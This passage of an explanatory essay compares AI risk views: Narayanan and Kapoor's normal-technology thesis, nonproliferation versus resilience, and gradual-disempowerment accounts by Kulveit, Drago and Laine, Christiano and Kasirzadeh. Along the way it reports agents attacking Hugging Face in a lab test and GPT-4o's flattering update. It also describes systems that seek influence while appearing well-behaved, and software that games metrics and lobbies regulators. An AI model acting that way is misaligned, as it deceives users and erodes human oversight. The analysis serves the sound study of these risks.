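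They also don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, alarms, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They expect market forces to encourage these methods, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, and they expect regulation to help where the market falls short.

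*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with the history of chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat the computer Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch in 1997. He then promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers, although according to the reply the human had become useless by about 2013. Doctorow's happy centaur, the person whom a machine helps, may be temporary in other fields too.

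Speed doesn't explain every such defeat. People's predictions of protein shapes had levelled off at around 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The reply also fairly objects that if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in "people with AI", then by definition AI can't overtake people. Control depends on whether the person in the team can still tell when the machine is wrong.

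The argument about weeding out bad systems also doesn't cover a laboratory's internal tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Competition may lead a laboratory to tolerate errors that a careful buyer wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, though armies may be the buyers most tempted to let AI make consequential decisions.

Their strongest point still stands, which is that companies and governments decide what access to give a system, and good engineering can make those decisions much safer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change by 2035. But slow adoption reflects how institutions behave, so it can't establish that systems not yet adopted are safe, or that a laboratory will keep them off the internet in the meantime.

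### Safety rules and concentrated power

The two fears lead to opposite policies on how many laboratories to allow. If a superintelligent system could escape from any laboratory, it makes sense to allow few of them. Governments could license developers, restrict chip exports, and ban open-weight models, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and think it would make matters worse.

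Restricting who may build AI leaves the remaining companies with less competition, which helps them extract value. If most products then depended on a few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. Only the licensed companies' own researchers could study the best systems closely. Enforcement would also have to become harsher as training got cheaper, until the government was monitoring ordinary data centres. A further argument, from political principle, is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

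Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm from any source. A bank or hospital that secures its computers is safer from both human hackers and rogue AI agents. They support open models and a variety of regulators, and want defenders to have the best AI. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were developed.

A simple calculation shows what the other side hopes to gain. If each laboratory has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system:

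chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of laboratories

If each laboratory carries a 1% risk a year, the combined risk is 9.6% with ten laboratories and 3% with three. Whether this reduction justifies the loss of competition depends on how realistic the 1% figure is and what the three remaining laboratories would do with their power. Secrecy or complacency could also raise each laboratory's risk. If it rose to 3.3%, three laboratories would be as dangerous as the original ten.

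Bengio thinks AI can be made safe without leaving a few companies in control of it. He would put independent scientists and members of the public on the boards of AI companies, and let outside researchers examine models under controls that stop them from taking copies. Elected governments, not chief executives, would decide when a model was too dangerous to release. He also doubts that widely available AI would protect everybody, because some weapons favour the attacker. A rogue system could prepare a disease in secret, while defenders would need time to find a cure. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defence against such a disease is to control the materials and equipment needed to make it, whether or not AI helped design it.

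Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several measures that don't require agreement about superintelligence, including compulsory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more openness from developers. These would also help against the danger Bengio fears. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can settle the dispute over open models, because releasing them serves one aim and undermines the other. For now they cautiously favour openness, and they want governments to be ready to change course. That readiness would be more credible if governments announced in advance which findings would lead them to restrict a model.

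## Whether extraction could grow into a loss of human control

Some researchers think extraction and loss of control could be stages of the same process. In their account, companies and governments first use AI to get more out of people, and later stop needing people at all. This could happen without any system escaping from a laboratory or becoming superintelligent.

### Corporations as artificial lifeforms

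Doctorow thinks something similar has already happened without AI. On Pluralistic, he describes limited liability corporations as artificial lifeforms that people built and then lost control of. He says they corrupt the ways people find out what is true and have conquered legislatures, agencies and courts. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, also described corporations as artificial agents, though in calmer terms. He thought robots were very unlikely to take over, but that people already shared the planet with corporations and had to decide what rights and duties these should have.

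The comparison holds in several ways. A corporation can pursue profit for a century while its staff come and go, and can do harm that no single employee wants. It has legal rights and can spend money to change the laws that restrain it.

The comparison between corporations and superintelligences holds less well for ability. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than human ones, minds that are better, and groups that together outdo any individual. Corporations come closest to the last kind. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, they beat individuals only at work that many people can do in parallel, and otherwise perform like a very able person at best. For example, a thousand clerks can process a thousand claims at once, but Garry Kasparov won a chess game in 1999 against more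 than 50,000 people who voted on each move.

Corporations also need people. Commonwealth Bank's staff could show that its voice bot was not reducing their work, and Klarna's customers could pay by card instead. The judges, jurors and legislators who restrain companies are people too. The law professor James Boyle says societies gave corporations rights because it was convenient, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*. A legislature can take back rights it granted for convenience. Doctorow's *Pluralistic* (2026) describes indigenous-led groups that rallied support for lawsuits with the idea that nature has legal rights, and forced corporations to abandon destructive projects.

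Corporations are therefore hard to control, but they haven't escaped control. AI could change this if it let them do without the people who now restrain them.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that human influence could erode without a sudden takeover, as institutions come to depend less on people. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need their work, money and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

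In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, that money would go to whoever owned the AI. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with more complicated ones, but AI might take those as well. A firm that kept people in charge would then lose to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would give employers another reason to use machines. Rising pay wouldn't mean that workers were safe. In a model Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

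Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, chose and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm and falls far short of a culture that could continue without people.

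States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. A government that got its money from AI companies and used machines for policing would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

Economic power can influence even a healthy state that might be expected to correct a bad economy. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes to smoking. Government support can also create a new weakness. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

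How far this process goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI first costs people 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each lost point costs them p points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them another e points of economic influence:

total economic loss = first loss ÷ (1 − p × e)

The total loss is about 13 points if p and e are both 0.5, and about 53 if both are 0.9. If their product reaches 1, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured these numbers or agreed on a scale, so it is conjecture that some loss would lead to total loss. The Industrial Revolution didn't start such a spiral, but its factories needed workers.

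Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In one, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the other, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. They count even the comfortable version as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer choose its future, though someone who cares mainly about how well people live might accept it.

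### What oil states suggest about AI states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on the incentives of governments and firms. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer junior staff, then hiring none, and later dismissing people at higher and higher levels. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Klarna's decision not to replace most people who leave looks like the beginning of this process, but it doesn't show that automation will reach the top.

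Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's power by voting or rebelling. A government that cared only about money would judge a school place by:

return on a school place = tax rate × rise in lifetime earnings − cost

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a 30% tax rate, the government collects an extra $150,000, for a gain of $50,000. If AI reduces the rise in earnings to $100,000, the government collects only $30,000 and loses $70,000. Parents may still want a human teacher, but Drago and Laine reply that nobody with the money would have a reason to pay for one. That doesn't follow if parents can still vote, since a government may fund schools to win elections.

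Drago and Laine take their evidence from countries that live off oil or minerals and so depend less on taxing their people. Such countries often neglect their citizens, but not always. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still serves its citizens well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think such differences reflect the threats rulers see to their own power.

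The oil states thus support only part of the argument. They show that a government that doesn't need taxpayers may neglect them, and that whether it does depends heavily on whether it has other reasons to keep them content. AI could be worse than oil if it also protected rulers from elections and revolts, which is plausible because automated surveillance could help a government find protesters early. But no oil state can show what would happen if a ruler needed neither workers nor police.

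Drago and Laine name a sign to watch, the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The theory would look much stronger if these governments came to depend on AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, which provides 75% of Saudi revenue. A small rise would be weak evidence, because it could come from a good year for profits or a higher tax rate.

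### Systems that pursue what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He points out that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages win votes more easily than which ones help voters decide well. Police can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes they prevented. Machine learning makes this difference matter more, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever improves the measure. If the measure is reported crime, some of the most effective strategies may be ones that stop people from reporting it.

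The flattering update to GPT-4o was a small example, since users' ratings rewarded worse answers. OpenAI withdrew it within days. People have often caught this kind of mistake before. In the 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to choose his diet. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he changed the instructions. Christiano expects people to keep correcting bad measures for a while, but he fears that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to see what has gone wrong, and that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has.

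Christiano writes that, in the short run, the forces that take control from people look much like companies lobbying against the public interest. This is the clearest link between his fear and Doctorow's. Both would expect a company to manipulate customers and regulators if that raised its profit, though Christiano expects AI to become far better at it than any human staff.

He also describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because doing so gets them more of it. A war or a large cyberattack could then make many automated systems fail at once, leaving people unable to recover. He warns that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that convinces them to prepare.

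Christiano explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to reverse course. He compared widespread use of AI to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. By then almost all workers would be AI systems, and they would oppose a return to the old arrangement.

### A telephone company that closes contacts

An invented telephone company can show how these steps might fit together. It judges its customer service by the number of contacts it closes:

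contacts closed = problems solved + customers who give up

The company's bot closes 900,000 of a million contacts. It solves 650,000 problems, and the other 250,000 customers give up. The company lets software experiment with menus, wording and waiting times to raise the number of closed contacts. Nobody at the company asks for worse service, but a year later the bot solves only 600,000 problems and 380,000 customers give up. Because the company counts both as closed contacts, its total rises 9% to 980,000, while the number of solved problems falls 8%.

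Many of these customers complain, so the company automates complaint handling and judges the new system by how many complaints it closes. The company then lets software set budgets and staff numbers. Because few complaints are open, the software cuts the remaining agents. When a regulator proposes that telephone companies publish their repeat-contact rates, another system writes objections tailored to each legislator and learns which arguments stop the proposal.

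| Stage | Who could still object | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bot closes contacts | Customers and agents | Companies already measure contacts that never reach a person |
| Software closes complaints | Complaint staff and courts | Companies use automation here, but its effect on customers is often unknown |
| Software runs the company | Directors and owners | Companies automate some decisions; full control is conjecture |
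| Software lobbies | Legislators and officials | AI persuades people in experiments; a campaign without people is conjecture |
| Most firms and the state depend on such systems | Voters | Conjecture |

A company can extract value only from people who have something it wants. Throughout the first four stages, the company still wants its customers' money, which gives them leverage. They lose that leverage in the last stage, when the company can prosper by selling to other automated businesses. Extraction therefore differs from disempowerment in more than degree, but it could make disempowerment easier, because a company that has silenced complaints and weakened its regulator has removed checks that people would need later.

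Disempowerment could also happen without any extraction. If every bot solved problems as well as the best human agents and every company passed its savings on to customers, people would be delighted with each product. After some decades, they might still find that they had no work, little bargaining power and no practical way to run things themselves. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people's influence as a whole could decline even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

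### Decline or collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In a decisive risk, one extremely powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into the AI-connected devices in people's homes. Each of these harms might have been survivable alone, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments, too distrusted to coordinate a response, drift into wars.

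| Account | What weakens people's position | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | People lose influence, perhaps in a rich and orderly world |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and firms stop gaining from investing in people | A small elite keeps the wealth, or nobody controls it |
| Christiano | AI pursues measures that no longer match what people want | A slow decline, possibly followed by a sudden breakdown |
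| Kasirzadeh | Many harms make society fragile | A shock causes a lasting collapse |

Kasirzadeh's scenario requires less capable AI than the others, since machines don't have to replace most people, but it assumes that society is more fragile. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and famines. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed some resilience, since most essential services kept running and scientists had vaccines within about a year. Her argument makes a worse catastrophe easier to imagine but gives little reason to expect a permanent collapse. She calls for simulations of how the harms interact, which could at least show which connections matter most.

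### What past reversals show

People have often reversed bad automation. Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs within about a month, and California suspended Cruise's driverless cars three weeks after a collision. Governments can correct their own systems too. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, calculating their debts from averages that often misstated their incomes. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay about 720 million Australian dollars.

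Robodebt ran for several years despite early warnings, but its reversal counts against the idea that automation only increases. People who expect gradual disempowerment can reply that all these corrections came from people whom institutions still needed or had to answer to, such as staff, voters and judges. That is a fair point about a distant future, but companies and governments will still need people for the next few years, so past reversals remain a good guide for that period.

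The reply must also leave the theory testable. If human influence is eroding, corrections should become slower and rarer, and workers' share of national income should fall for longer than an ordinary recession would explain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. Nobody can yet say what level of any of these would be dangerous, but researchers could still publish the trends every year.

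Extraction can also last for decades without leading to a loss of human control. Tobacco companies misled smokers for much of the 20th century, and American insurers were refusing too much care before they had AI. The harm was severe in both cases, but customers, courts and governments kept their basic powers. Finding more extraction should therefore raise one's estimate of the likelihood of gradual disempowerment only slightly. Evidence that firms can run whole departments without people, and that the displaced workers can't find other valuable work, should raise it much more.

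Another objection is that somebody will own the machines. If shareholders keep control, most people may lose power while humanity as a whole doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument that ownership is a weak defence during rapid growth, since England's landowners started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports their point only partly, because the landowners lost to other people and today's investors can buy shares in the new industry. Still, it suggests that workers with small pension funds shouldn't expect those funds to replace the bargaining power of a job.

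### Remedies for each danger

A sudden escape would require different remedies from a slow decline. Protecting jobs wouldn't stop an agent from breaking out of a test, and a perfectly secure laboratory could still sell systems that made most workers unnecessary. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of regulators that watch particular industries and share signs of accumulating harm.

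| Policy | Extraction | Gradual loss of influence | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reach a person who can fix the problem | Helps | Helps a little | No effect |
| Independent audits of random cases | Helps | Helps while people control the audits | Little effect |
| Compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on corporate lobbying | Helps | Helps | May help regulators act |
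| Easier switching between companies | Helps | Could help or harm | Little effect |
| Taxes on AI profits, paid out to everyone | Compensates some victims | Could help or harm | No effect |
| Secure tests and close monitoring of agents | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Licences for only a few laboratories | Could harm | Could harm | May help |

Competition helps customers leave a company that treats them badly, but it also pushes companies to replace people if AI is cheaper and better. A policy that promotes competition can therefore reduce extraction and speed up disempowerment. Payments funded by AI taxes would make citizens depend on a government that might not need them. A legal right to the payments, which a new government couldn't easily cancel, would reduce this danger without removing it.

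Drago and Laine propose to spread AI widely, build tools that help people instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. They also want better defences against attacks, partly so that nobody can use the threat of attack to justify putting AI in a few hands. But developers may not cooperate, and employers can still use these tools to cut staff.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals might achieve little. Restrictions on AI remove some of its benefits, and the more they remove, the harder companies will try to evade them. A country that restricts AI alone may also fall behind countries that don't. The researchers expect such rules to be mainly stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. The lack of a plan is a reason to study the problem, but it should also make governments cautious about making large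 sacrifices now for a remedy that might not work.

One of their proposals, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, could fail by turning the overseers into what Doctorow calls reverse centaurs. If an insurer gives a doctor 30 seconds to review each refusal and penalises her for disagreeing with the software, the law only ensures that there is someone to blame. A useful rule would require the insurer to give her enough time, not punish her for disagreeing, and report how often she overrules the software. Regulators could also insert refusals they know to be wrong and count how many she catches.
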